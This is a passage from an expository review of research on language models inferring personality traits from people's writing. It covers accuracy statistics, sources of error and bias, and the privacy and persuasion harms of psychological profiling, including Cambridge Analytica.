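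In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) asked a large sample of people open-ended questions, some generic and some aimed at a particular trait. Answers to the trait-specific questions produced scores closer to self-reports because they contained more information relevant to the trait. For example, someone asked to describe herself may write only about her job and her garden, but if she is asked how she spends a free Saturday with other people, she has to reveal something about her extraversion.

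Even elicited text omits what people prefer not to mention. Ringwald and colleagues found that the models rated people as more agreeable and less narcissistic than people rated themselves in questionnaires. The researchers suggest that people rarely mention antagonistic behaviour when they talk about their day but will admit to it when asked.

*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) is the early reference point for purely incidental text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated personality zero-shot from Facebook updates, and their estimates correlated with self-reports at 0.29 on average, somewhat below what Park, Schwartz and colleagues had achieved with a model trained on Facebook writing. Marengo and colleagues found weaker correlations, from 0.13 for neuroticism to 0.23 for extraversion, even though they gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5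 Pro two years of posts by 1,214 Italians, repeated each prompt ten times and averaged all the results. Part of the gap may be due to stricter statistics, since the lower figures exclude anything the models could have picked up from a person's age and sex.

The researchers also report a higher range, 0.18 to 0.31, which corrects for the ten-item questionnaire they used. A short questionnaire is a noisy yardstick, and the standard correction is

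corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the questionnaire)

The agreeableness scale had a reliability of only 0.32, and correcting for this raises the observed correlation from 0.14 to about 0.24. The corrected figure estimates how well the models would agree with a perfectly reliable questionnaire, but the correction doesn't make their estimate for any one person more accurate.

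The two models' estimates agreed with each other (0.58 to 0.83 with both years pooled) far better than with people's own accounts of themselves. The estimates were also fairly stable from one year's posts to the next (0.44 to 0.60). A developer who checks one model against another, or this year's profile against last year's, can therefore find close agreement even when the profile hardly matches the person's own account.

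The models also misjudged the general level of some traits, rating people as much less conscientious than those people rated themselves. On the seven-point scale, their estimates of conscientiousness were off by 2.01 points on average, compared with 2.05 for random numbers, a very weak baseline. The study's figures imply that giving everybody the sample's average score would have produced an average squared error of at most about 3.3, compared with the models' 5.22.

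### Interviews, where prompting failed

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested whether elicited text is enough for models to infer personality well, using long personal interviews from five earlier studies of how people adjust to stress. The participants included firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injuries and first-year students. They spoke for up to three minutes on each of several questions, starting with what they had done the day before. The 518 people with usable questionnaires produced almost 3,000 words each.

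GPT-4.1 mini and two open models estimated participants' trait scores both directly and item by item. The highest correlation for a trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no other trait exceeded 0.15. The best single item was "tends to be lazy", at 0.27. Chain-of-thought prompting did not help. A related model, GPT-4o mini, gave nearly the same trait scores each time the researchers repeated the prompt, with reliabilities from 0.81 to 1.00, but those scores were not valid. The journal version, by Zhu (2025), added the newer GPT-5 mini, whose correlations in a later analysis of the same interviews ranged from −0.09 to 0.16.

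In the later analysis, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) suggest that Wright and colleagues did so much better because of how the interviews were structured. When every firefighter has to describe a frightening incident, the question decides much of the answer, whereas people who can talk about anything reveal something by their choice of subject. The models also differed. Wright and colleagues averaged the results of seven full commercial models, while the interview studies used single models that were mostly small. The ten-item questionnaire in the interview studies was noisy as well, but noise can't be the main reason for the gap, because correcting GPT-5 mini's best result for it raises the correlation only from 0.16 to 0.19.

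### What training adds

The same analysis compared prompting with methods that learn from scored interviews. The researchers trained those methods on four fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest, about 104 people. Each cell shows a correlation with self-reports.

| Trait | GPT-5 mini, asked directly | Text vectors and ridge regression | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
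| Openness | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.09 and −0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.69 and 0.72 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.25 | 0.39 and 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.63 and 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.42 and 0.40 |

LoRA versions of two smaller open models did less well, with a best result of 0.35. Training on a few hundred people can be unstable. On extraversion, the two fine-tuning runs scored 0.39 and 0.17 despite identical settings.

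The figures for conscientiousness are suspiciously high. Correcting for the questionnaire's noise raises 0.72 to 0.86, far above the agreement between people and their own friends or partners. One possible explanation is that the results pool five groups. Each group was asked different interview questions, and a firefighter's transcript is easy to tell from a student's. If the groups also differed in average conscientiousness, a model could score well by recognising the group and giving each member its typical score, without learning anything about the individual. Consistent with this explanation, the regression on text vectors did no better with more training data. For conscientiousness, it reached 0.58 after training on just 82 people and declined as more were added. A test within a single group would show whether the explanation is right.

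Chawota and colleagues provide independent evidence that training helps. They compared scoring methods on their open-ended answers and found that agreement with self-reports was higher for more sophisticated and more customised models. Zero-shot scoring agreed least and fine-tuned models agreed most, though every method had some validity. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that zero-shot scores could match purpose-built models from other studies, but Chawota and colleagues' comparison is fairer because they ran all the methods on the same answers.

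Their most striking result, an average correlation of 0.83, came from models trained to predict evaluators' ratings of the answers rather than the writers' self-reports. Like the observers' ratings in the previous section, these ratings are easier to predict than self-reports. The correlation shows that a model can replace a human rater of such answers, but it doesn't measure whether either judges the writer correctly.

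Fine-tuning therefore looks like the best choice for an organisation that has scored texts of the kind it wants to analyse. A developer building a twin of Ruth from her posts usually has no such texts and has to rely on zero-shot scores.

### Yes-or-no labels

Di Cursi and colleagues concluded that models are not yet suitable for zero-shot personality scoring, perhaps the most negative verdict on the method. They tested GPT-4 and four small open models on three collections: 2,467 stream-of-consciousness essays, the Facebook updates of about 250 people, and 14,221 Reddit posts. The models had to say whether each trait was present or absent. Only 13 of 135 experiments reached an F1 score of 0.5 for both "present" and "absent".

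F1 combines precision, the share of a model's "present" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of truly "present" cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The researchers calculated F1 separately for "present" and "absent". If half of 100 writers are extraverts and a model labels 90 of the 100 as extraverts, including 48 of the real ones, its F1 is 0.69 for extraverts but only 0.27 for introverts. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5 on both for evenly divided groups like those in the essay collection. So most of the experiments failed because the model gave the same answer too often. Longer prompts with descriptions of the traits led the models to answer "present" even more often.

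A model that calls everyone extraverted may still rank people in roughly the right order. If it rates introverts at 3.5 and extraverts at 4.2, the correlation can be respectable. A misplaced threshold lowers accuracy on binary labels but doesn't affect correlations. Binary labels also put someone slightly below the middle in the same category as a recluse.

The two kinds of result can be put on one scale. If scores follow a bell curve and both the true and the estimated scores are split at the middle, then

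accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

Di Cursi and colleagues put the accuracy of the best earlier tools on the essays at about 55% to 65%, equivalent to correlations between 0.16 and 0.45. In another study they review, GPT-4's best correlations on these essays and a second collection were 0.25 to 0.29, which would equal an accuracy of 58% or 59%. The verdicts "not suitable" and "moderate agreement" can therefore describe nearly the same performance.

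Two other choices made the task harder. The simple prompt for the open models told them to judge the content of the text rather than the person, because many models refuse to assess people. But an extravert can write a post that expresses no extraversion. Also, half of the Reddit posts had 25 words or fewer.

### How much text is enough?

Twenty-five words are too few to infer personality from, but no study has established a minimum. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini different amounts of each interview. With 100 tokens (word fragments), most correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 tokens, they rose to about 0.22 for agreeableness and conscientiousness. Using the full interview did not raise the correlations further, and the errors grew. Marengo and colleagues found that adding a second year of posts, which more than doubled the material, raised the correlations by at most 0.04.

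Diminishing returns are what measurement theory predicts. If one diary yields a score with reliability *ρ*, the average over *n* diaries has a reliability of

n × ρ ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ringwald and colleagues report an average reliability of 0.70 for the models' scores. If that figure refers to the full set of 15 diaries, a single diary would have a reliability of about 0.13, five would have 0.44 and thirty would have 0.82. The second 15 diaries would therefore add much less than the first 15. More text of the same kind also can't correct a bias in it.

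This is a problem for systems that keep updating a profile as someone talks. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that estimates 22 characteristics from a user's conversations, including the Big Five, attachment style and loneliness, and passes them to the user's digital twin. The model may leave a characteristic blank when it has too little evidence. Otherwise it gives each estimate a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and the system treats 1 − *c* as the estimate's variance. The system then averages old and new estimates, weighting each by one divided by its variance.

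Suppose the system starts with an extraversion estimate of 0.50 for Ruth, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a variance of 0.25. A lively message suggests 0.80 with a confidence of 0.6, which moves the estimate to 0.62. A message about a quiet weekend then suggests 0.30 with a confidence of 0.9, which lowers the estimate to 0.42. The second message has four times the weight of the first only because the model assigned it a higher confidence, and such confidence is often misplaced. The variance also shrinks with every message, even when the message adds nothing new.

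Lin and colleagues report that the system's prediction sets, which are ranges of possible answers, contained the right answer 92% to 98% of the time. A wide enough range always contains the right answer, so this figure doesn't measure how closely the profile matches a self-report.

In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) released the longest personal records in this research, which are ten people's conversations with an AI companion over up to 120 days. The records range from 115 to 12,627 messages, and half have fewer than 500. The researchers had models compile a persona of how each person thinks, feels and decides, with every entry tied to the messages that support it, and people audited the results. Three AI systems then tried to rebuild these personas from the full histories, and each reached an F1 of 0.71. A system would get that score if, for example, it found 80% of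 the true entries and 64% of its own entries were correct.

RealCompanion cannot show how much text is needed to score a trait, because it judges systems against what people revealed in the chats, not against a questionnaire. It does show that systems with access to the whole record still read more into people than they had disclosed. In one example, a companion relies on a mistaken line in its persona and congratulates a user on a job that the user was unsure about.

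## Why can an inferred profile be wrong about the person?

Even a tool that performs exactly as well as its makers report will misjudge many individuals. Suppose that a tool's scores correlate with self-reports at 0.4, about what the best models trained on Facebook posts achieve. It reads the forum posts of Joan, Ruth's gloomy friend, and places her 1.5 standard deviations above average on neuroticism. If scores follow a bell curve, the best prediction of Joan's self-report score is much closer to the average:

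best prediction = correlation × inferred score = 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6

standard error = √(1 − correlation²) = √(1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.92

Both results are in standard deviations. The standard error is the typical distance between such a prediction and the true score. With that error, Joan's 95% range runs from 1.2 below average to 2.4 above. At the ends of that range, she would be calmer than almost nine people in ten or more anxious than 99 in 100.

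Statisticians call this pull toward the average shrinkage. It is necessary because an extreme inferred score usually reflects both the trait and luck. Some people the tool rates as very anxious really are, but others happened to post mostly while worried about something temporary, such as blight on their tomatoes. The table shows what an inferred score of 1.5 means at different correlations.

| Correlation | Best prediction | Standard error | Chance of being above average at all | Chance of being at least 1.5 above |
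|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 62% | 11% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 74% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 87% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 98% | 31% |

If inferred and actual scores correlate at 0.4, calling someone with Joan's inferred score "more anxious than average" is wrong about one time in four. Only one in six people with that score is at least as anxious as the tool indicates.

A regression trained on questionnaire scores shrinks its predictions toward the average, because extreme predictions that are wrong add heavily to the squared error it minimises. A zero-shot language model has no such scores to train on, so its extreme ratings are not shrunk, which can make a profile worse than none. If inferred scores have the same average and spread as self-reports, their average squared error is 2 × (1 − correlation), in squared standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.4, this error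 is 1.20, compared with 1.00 for giving everybody the average score and 0.84 for shrunken scores. Unshrunken scores are more accurate than the average score only when the correlation exceeds 0.5.

A developer can shrink inferred trait scores toward the average, but needs to know how strongly inferred and measured scores correlate for similar people and similar text. Shrinking also doesn't change how people rank on a trait, and when the correlation is low, it makes most profiles look alike.

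### Topic, audience and self-presentation

A correlation summarises a whole group, so a profile of one person can be less accurate than the correlation suggests. Accuracy also depends heavily on why the person was writing. For the GPT-4 chatbot experiment mentioned in the previous section, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) report in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* that the average correlation fell from 0.44 when the chatbot was assessing personality to 0.22 when it only had to get to know the user, and to 0.12 when it was a plain assistant. With a log of ordinary requests, the best prediction for Joan would therefore fall from 0.6 to about 0.2 above average.

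The remedy is to ask people for relevant text. Users found a chatbot that assessed their personality about as natural and pleasant as one that was only sociable, although the assessing chatbot was also instructed to hide what it was doing.

Tools trained on one kind of text can fail on another. *Automatic Extraction of Personality from Text* (2019) describes a model trained mostly on text from online forums. According to a review, *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (2021), the model's R² was below zero on two other collections, which means its squared error was larger than if it had guessed the average for everybody. The change of text may not be the only cause, because the model was trained on strangers' ratings, while the new collections used self-reports. In another study covered by the review, moving models between Facebook posts and transcribed speech lowered their accuracy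 from 0.67 to 0.60 in one case and from 0.61 to 0.53 in the other. Developers should therefore test a tool on the kind of text it will receive.

An inferred profile can be wrong because some of the text it is based on may not be the person's own writing. *Promises and Perils of Inferring Personality on GitHub* (van Mil, Rastogi and Zaidman, 2021) compared scores from three older tools, including IBM's, with questionnaire results from 267 software developers. Deleting blocks of code from the developers' comments cut the average error by up to 36%, depending on the tool and trait, and deleting web addresses cut it by up to 18%. The researchers also removed quotations, since those are other people's words. One tool treated exclamation marks as a sign of conscientiousness and neuroticism, but on GitHub an exclamation mark can be part of the code for inserting an image. Even after cleaning the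 text, the researchers warned against using the scores to make decisions about individuals. This warning matters more where the law requires personal data to be accurate.

Writers also choose what to show, which may be why models rated the diarists in the study by Ringwald and colleagues as more agreeable than the diarists rated themselves. In the interviews that Zhu and colleagues used, models put nearly 300 more of the 518 people in the "high" group for agreeableness or conscientiousness than belonged there. But Peters and Matz found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 underestimated both traits from Facebook posts and overestimated neuroticism.

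A developer can measure such a bias using questionnaires from some similar writers, then subtract it. This corrects the scores on average, but not the error for a person who is unusually guarded. A direct test of self-presentation would have the same people write once candidly and once to impress, but no such test of these tools was found.

### Short samples and passing moods

A handful of posts can misrepresent somebody by chance, but Peters and Matz found that 20 Facebook updates, about 340 words, gave a good part of the accuracy they got from 200 updates. For the older tools on GitHub, van Mil and colleagues considered scores from fewer than 100 words unreliable and saw little improvement beyond 600 to 1,200 words for most traits. Requiring a minimum length is an easy remedy. IBM's service, for example, refused any text below 100 words.

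Even a large writing sample can produce a wrong profile if it all comes from the same bad week. If Joan wrote 2,000 despairing words after a flood, software could mistake her mood for a trait. The evidence for this is indirect. In the diary study, models' scores agreed better with people's reports from the same days than with a questionnaire from before the diaries began. Passing moods could explain this, but so could differences between the two sets of questions. An experiment that altered people's moods and then rescored their Big Five traits would settle the question, but none has come to light. Until then, using writing from several months is a sensible precaution.

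### Second languages, dialects and changing vocabulary

People writing in a second language may sound simpler or blunter than they are. On GitHub, all three tools gave lower openness scores to developers who were not fluent in English than to those who were. But the less fluent developers also rated themselves lower, at 0.64 compared with 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the tools may have been right. The tools' errors were larger for fluent writers on some traits and for non-fluent writers on others. Only 18 people said they were not fluent, too few to settle the question. There seems to be no similar comparison for current language models.

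The evidence on dialect is stronger. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, paired 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects with standard German versions. They presented each pair to ten language models as the work of two writers and asked which writer each of ten adjectives fitted. The bias score was

bias = (share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype) + (share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite) − 1

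A score of 0 means no pattern, and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype. The average score for adjectives from research on conscientiousness, such as "sloppy" and "organized", was between 0.70 and 0.90 for every dialect. At 0.80, about nine in ten adjectives follow the stereotype. The models also tended to call dialect writers closed-minded, which is the low end of openness.

Since the two versions had the same content, the dialect must have caused the difference. Unfamiliar spelling doesn't fully explain it, because deliberately garbled standard German produced a weaker bias. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family. A forced choice between two writers can turn a slight preference into a high score, so the experiment doesn't measure how many points a dialect writer would lose on a trait scale.

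Telling the model that the writer uses a dialect is a poor remedy, because Bui and colleagues found that naming the dialect usually increased the bias. Translating the text first would remove the dialect cue, but nobody appears to have tested whether this makes trait scores more accurate. Until someone does, a developer could leave conscientiousness and openness out of the profile of anyone who writes in a dialect.

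Vocabulary also changes within a language. Karl and Fischer (2026), in *Don't Pull Any Old Personality Taxonomy From the Shelf*, counted trait words in 317 students' descriptions of themselves, using one list about 40 years old and another that the students had supplied. The lists shared only about 20% of their words. Counts of high-conscientiousness words correlated with self-reports at 0.04 using the old list and 0.18 using the new one. For openness, the correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.24, although the new list also had far more openness words. Taking the vocabulary from the group being studied therefore helps with some traits, but even the new list was a weak guide to any one student's personality.

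### Text that AI has edited or drafted

If Joan has a chatbot polish her posts, the software partly profiles the chatbot. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, tested this effect on 2,348 essays by people with known Big Five scores. They trained personality classifiers on the original essays, then applied them to language models' rewrites. The average F1 fell from 0.658 to 0.602, while random guessing scored 0.514, so the rewriting removed nearly 40% of the classifiers' advantage over chance.

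The new errors also tended in particular directions. Rewritten essays made their authors look more open, more agreeable and less extraverted, so if Joan's essay were polished, she would sound more pleasant and more reserved than she is.

Some cues remained after rewriting. Negative emotion words correlated with neuroticism at 0.19 before and 0.20 after. Sourati and colleagues list pronouns among the cues for extraversion that rewriting erased, although the correlation between the two fell only from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough to lose statistical significance.

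Asking for a light edit may not prevent the problem. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) found that models changed the meaning of essays even when told to correct only the grammar. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) cites work in which minimal edits sharply reduced first-person expression. Such edits could mislead word-counting tools, which use "I" and "me" as cues. AI detectors also do worse on human writing that AI has revised, according to the same paper, so a developer can't rely on them to filter it out.

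Safer material includes unedited drafts, recorded speech and anything from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though the person may have changed since producing older material. Training a tool on edited text might also recover some accuracy. No measurement of trait accuracy has turned up for text that AI drafted from a short instruction. Such text contains so little of the person's own wording that a tool may have little to infer from except the choice of subject.

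### Differences by age and gender

Peters and Matz also compared their results by gender and age among 1,000 Facebook users. Women rated themselves higher than men on agreeableness and neuroticism, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated women higher on every trait except neuroticism. Both models made larger errors for men on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, while GPT-4 made larger errors for women on extraversion. GPT-3.5 made larger errors for older users on openness and conscientiousness but smaller errors on agreeableness. GPT-4's errors did not differ by age.

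However, the correlations between inferred scores and self-reports did not differ significantly between men and women. The models ranked people about equally well within each group, but some of their scores were too high or too low on average. A developer who has questionnaire results from both groups can correct the average for each one separately.

The average user in this study was 24, so "older" means the older half of a young sample, and the results provide little evidence about pensioners. In the chatbot experiment, where the average age was 38, Peters and colleagues found only a few differences by age, gender, race, education or income, which they consider a preliminary result because the subgroups were small.

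### Stereotypes in place of evidence

When the evidence about a person is thin, a model can fill the gaps with a stereotype. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, using 46 people's browsing on Amazon. Clicks may reveal less about personality than posts do, so the results may not carry over to text. Claude Opus 4.6 first turned each person's browsing into a written persona. Two methods used only one persona per person. In one, the model estimated the Big Five directly from the persona, and in the other, it answered a 90-item questionnaire in that role.

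| Method | Mean absolute error on a 1-to-5 scale |
|---|---|
| Single reading, by either method | 0.945 |
| Published population averages for everybody | 0.836 |
| Seven hypotheses, weighted | 0.762 |
| The sample's own averages for everybody | 0.662 |

The single readings predicted personality less accurately than a guess that ignored the browsing. Chen and colleagues call the problem persona bias and give the example of taking every careful shopper for an anxious introvert. The average correlations between the predictions and personality were −0.01 and −0.10. Chen and colleagues describe the predictions as anti-correlated with personality, but in a group of 46, correlations this small are better evidence that the predictions held no usable information than that they tended to be the reverse of the truth. The high error is consistent with this, because predictions that vary without following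 people's true scores are less accurate than predicting the average score for everyone.

Their remedy was to have the model write seven different explanations of the same behaviour and consider whether the opposite end of each trait could explain it equally well. The system then combined the seven scores with the population average:

estimate = (sum of each hypothesis's weight × its score + prior weight × population average) ÷ (sum of the hypotheses' weights + prior weight)

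The prior gets more weight when the evidence is weak. Suppose Ruth spends an hour comparing lawnmowers. She might be nervous about the purchase (which would put her emotional stability at 1.5), short of money (3.0) or fond of machinery (4.0). If each explanation has a weight of 0.5, and the population average of 3.1 has a weight of 1.5, the estimate is 2.97, whereas an estimate based only on nervousness would be 1.5.

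This approach lowered the error to 0.762 and raised the average correlation to 0.10, but the 95% range for that correlation, from −0.05 to 0.26, includes zero. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the extra hypotheses from the effect of blending in the population average, which can reduce error without any knowledge of the individual. Using the group's own averages would have reduced the error further. The method reduced bad guesses, much as averaging several models can, but the experiment doesn't establish that the browsing revealed anyone's personality. Its estimates of emotional stability were still wrong, and it cost about $79 per person.

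### Confidence without accuracy

A tool that flagged its doubtful guesses would still be useful, but ChatGPT did this poorly in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, which asked GPT-4o for a confidence value from 0 to 1 with every trait score. On student essays, GPT-4o was more confident when it gave higher trait scores, but those scores were, if anything, less accurate.

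The researchers then gave the model fewer and fewer tweets from each of 294 people. The correlations between its scores and their self-reports fell toward zero. The model's confidence values also fell, but they stayed fairly high even for conscientiousness and openness, where the correlation had almost vanished. Any system that weights its estimates by such values, as the digital-twin prototype of Lin and colleagues does, will therefore give too much weight to weak evidence.

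A developer can measure uncertainty better by running the tool on writing by people whose scores are already known. The developer can record the typical error for each trait and length of text, and include the matching errors in every new profile. If the error for a trait is no smaller than the error from guessing the average score, the developer should leave that trait blank.

### Is self-report the right yardstick?

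All of these errors are measured against self-report scores, and people can be wrong about themselves. Joan may call herself calm because she is comparing herself with her sisters, who are less calm. The ChatGPT study suggests comparing software with human judges instead, since both assess the writer from outside. But judges who see only the text may make the same mistakes as the software, such as reading too much into swearing, and their agreement could then be mistaken for accuracy.

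People who know the writer are a better source on her personality than she is. They have seen whether she turns up on time and how she treats waiters, and they have less reason to flatter her. Their view is also limited, because a colleague may never see her private worries.

Peters and Matz had ratings from Facebook friends for 68 of their users. These correlated with self-reports at 0.30 on average and with GPT-4's scores at 0.28. On conscientiousness, the models' scores and the friends' ratings agreed with each other more than either agreed with the self-reports. That could mean that people misjudge their own conscientiousness, or that the models and friends are wrong in the same way. We can't tell from this study which explanation is right, because the friends answered just ten questions and, with only 68 people, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.50.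 A better measure of personality would combine self-reports with fuller ratings from several people who know the writer in different settings.

Errors in self-reports make tools look somewhat less accurate than they are. In Soto and John's sample, self-reports and descriptions by friends and partners correlated at 0.56. If both measure the same trait equally well and their errors are unrelated, each correlates with the trait at √0.56, or about 0.75. A tool that correlates with self-reports at 0.40 would then correlate with the trait at 0.40 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.53, provided that it doesn't share the self-reports' errors. The standard error of Joan's score would fall from 0.92 to 0.85.

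## What harm can profiling people from their writing do, and how is it regulated?

A personality profile can harm someone whether or not it is accurate. If software mistakes Joan's gloomy posts for lasting anxiety, an employer may turn her down for a job she would do well. If Joan really is anxious and has told almost no one, an accurate score reveals to the employer something she chose to keep private. More accurate software would make unfair rejections rarer, but it would also expose more of what people keep to themselves.

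Joan also loses control over what others know about her. She wrote her posts for the allotment society, and she cannot find out who has run them through a trait tool or how it scored her. Someone who knows her weak points could use them to sell her things or sway her vote.

Modest accuracy is a bigger problem for the person being profiled than for a company that profiles a million people. The company can still make a profit because its mistakes average out, but each person gets only one score, and no other scores offset an error in it.

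### myPersonality and Cambridge Analytica

The psychologist David Stillwell launched myPersonality in 2007 as a Facebook app that let people take real personality questionnaires and see their results. Millions did, and many agreed to share their Facebook profiles for research. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which Stillwell co-wrote, reports that the database paired users' Likes with their scores on a 100-item questionnaire. The app closed in 2012, but its owners kept sharing the data with outside researchers, without names. In 2018 journalists reported that a working username and password for the data had been on a public website for about four years.

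Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, got its data from a different app. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, paid people to take a personality test through an app that also collected data about their Facebook friends. About 270,000 people installed it, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million were affected, hardly any of whom had agreed to take part. Facebook's rules at the time let apps collect friends' data but not pass it on.

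The studies that Marengo and Montag pooled show that Likes carry some information about traits. But Kogan wrote to colleagues in 2018 that his predictions were six times as likely to get all five of a person's traits wrong as to get all five right. No public evidence shows that the company's messages changed anyone's vote. Matz and colleagues mention press reports that a 2016 presidential campaign used psychological profiles to keep people from voting, but they say it is uncertain whether the reports are true.

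Cambridge Analytica closed in May 2018, weeks after the story broke. Britain's data protection regulator fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum at the time, and in 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined it $5 billion for a wider set of privacy failures. The British regulator finished its investigation in 2020 and reported that the consultancy had mostly used widely available methods, and that some staff had worried about the gap between the consultancy's public claims and its work.

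### Do messages matched to personality persuade people?

Matz and colleagues ran the best-known field test. Facebook let advertisers select people by their Likes but not by personality, so the researchers used myPersonality to find Likes typical of high or low scorers. Liking "Stargate", for example, was typical of introverts, and liking "Making People Laugh" was typical of extraverts. For two products, they showed each audience some adverts written for its own end of the trait and some written for the opposite end. For the third, a puzzle game aimed at a mostly introverted audience, they compared a tailored advert with the company's standard one. The rates below come from the paper's counts.

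| Product | Matched advert compared with | Sales or installs per 100,000 people, matched | Sales or installs per 100,000 people, other advert | People reached per extra sale or install |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | Advert for the opposite end of extraversion | 15 | 10 | About 19,000 |
| Crossword app | Advert for the opposite end of openness | 661 | 507 | About 650 |
| Puzzle game | The company's standard advert | 374 | 324 | About 2,000 |

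The beauty retailer's matched adverts led to about 50% more sales, or five extra sales for every 100,000 women reached, but no more clicks. The crossword app result came from people low in openness. Highly open people installed the app slightly more often after the mismatched advert (0.54% against 0.48%), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Only the puzzle game experiment compared a tailored advert with an ordinary one. The tailored version offered a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day, while the standard one opened with "Ready? FIRE!" and promised intense action. The calmer text may simply have been the better advert, although Matz and colleagues report further evidence that this doesn't explain the whole effect.

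Dean Eckles and two other marketing researchers raised a more basic objection in 2018. Facebook's software shows each advert to the people it predicts will respond, rather than at random, so two adverts aimed at the same audience can reach different kinds of people. In the crossword campaign, one advert reached 18,210 people in the low-openness audience and the other reached 8,926.

The wider literature gives little reason to expect larger effects than Matz and colleagues estimated, although they consider their estimates conservative because they guessed each person's personality from a single Like. Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026), in *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, pooled 41 studies and found that digital traces predict only about 5% of the variation in personality (a correlation of about 0.22). Messages tailored to personality had negligible effects on behaviour.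 After the researchers controlled for flaws in the studies' design and evaluation, the combined effect of inferring personality and tailoring messages to it approached zero.

The combined effect is so small partly because the two steps multiply. If the response to a message rises steadily with the trait, and the inferred score matters only through the trait, then

gain per unit of inferred score = correlation × gain per unit of true score

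with both scores in standard deviations. Suppose that an advert for extraverts wins two extra buyers per 1,000 people for each standard deviation of real extraversion. An advertiser who has only inferred scores, at a correlation of 0.22, gains 0.44 of a buyer.

Language models can write a separate message for each person at almost no cost. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments in which messages that ChatGPT had adapted to people's psychological profiles generally persuaded better than unmatched or generic ones, especially for openness and extraversion. It also describes an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which political messages that GPT-4 tailored to up to nine personal attributes did no better, on average, than a well-written generic message.

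The largest test also found little benefit from personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models argued with 76,977 British adults about political issues. Giving the models information about the user added 0.43 percentage points of opinion change, with a 95% range from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method of personalising added more than one point. A plain instruction to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.34 points, and an instruction to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.60. The models were given users' attitudes and demographics, not trait scores, so the experiment doesn't rule out a larger effect for traits.

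Most tests that did use traits had no generic message for comparison. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one-line phone adverts for people high in openness or neuroticism. Highly open readers gave the openness advert 4.14 out of 5 for purchase intention, and other readers gave it 3.69. The neuroticism advert scored lower with its intended readers than with others (3.77 against 4.15), but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the study compared different people reading the same advert, the openness result may partly reflect open people's liking for new phones.

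Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, asked people to choose between GPT-4 messages written for high and low scorers on a personality trait. In the first study, only one of four combinations of trait and topic showed a matching effect, meaning that people preferred the message written for their personality more than others did. Highly conscientious people preferred the conscientious message about flu vaccination more than other people did, by about 0.7 standard deviations. For smartwatches, readers generally preferred the low-openness message, which listed useful functions, to the high-openness one, which described the watch as an extension of the wearer's individuality. When the researchers made GPT-4 mention the same product features in both versions, matching effects appeared for several traits and topics. Some wording still suited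 the topic whatever the reader's personality, such as extraverted language for a music festival.

A matched message can beat a mismatched one without being much better than a generic one, because the mismatched message may put people off. Suppose readers rate a matched advert at 5.2 out of 7, a generic one at 5.0 and a mismatched one at 4.4. The matched advert scores 0.8 higher than the mismatched one but only 0.2 higher than the generic one. If the advertiser relies on inferred scores with a correlation of 0.4, about 63% of people get the matched version and the rest get the mismatched one, so the average rating is 4.9, slightly below the generic advert's 5.0.

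In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave participants ten cents to keep or split among charities after reading appeals tailored to their own demographic group, to a different group or to no group. One experiment found only a gain from correct tailoring, and the other found only a penalty for appeals tailored to the wrong group. The appeals were tailored by age, gender, politics and religion, which participants had reported themselves, so an advertiser working from inferred traits would make more mistakes.

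The most favourable recent figure comes from *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), in which ten models scored 18% higher for persuasion in debates when they could read the other party's profile. The other party was a language model playing that profile, and the same model also served as judge. A check with five human participants found only moderate correlations with the simulated conversations.

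Results also depend on what researchers count as persuasion. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews experiments in which a chatbot's expressed personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change what they donated. People may therefore rate a message as persuasive without acting on it.

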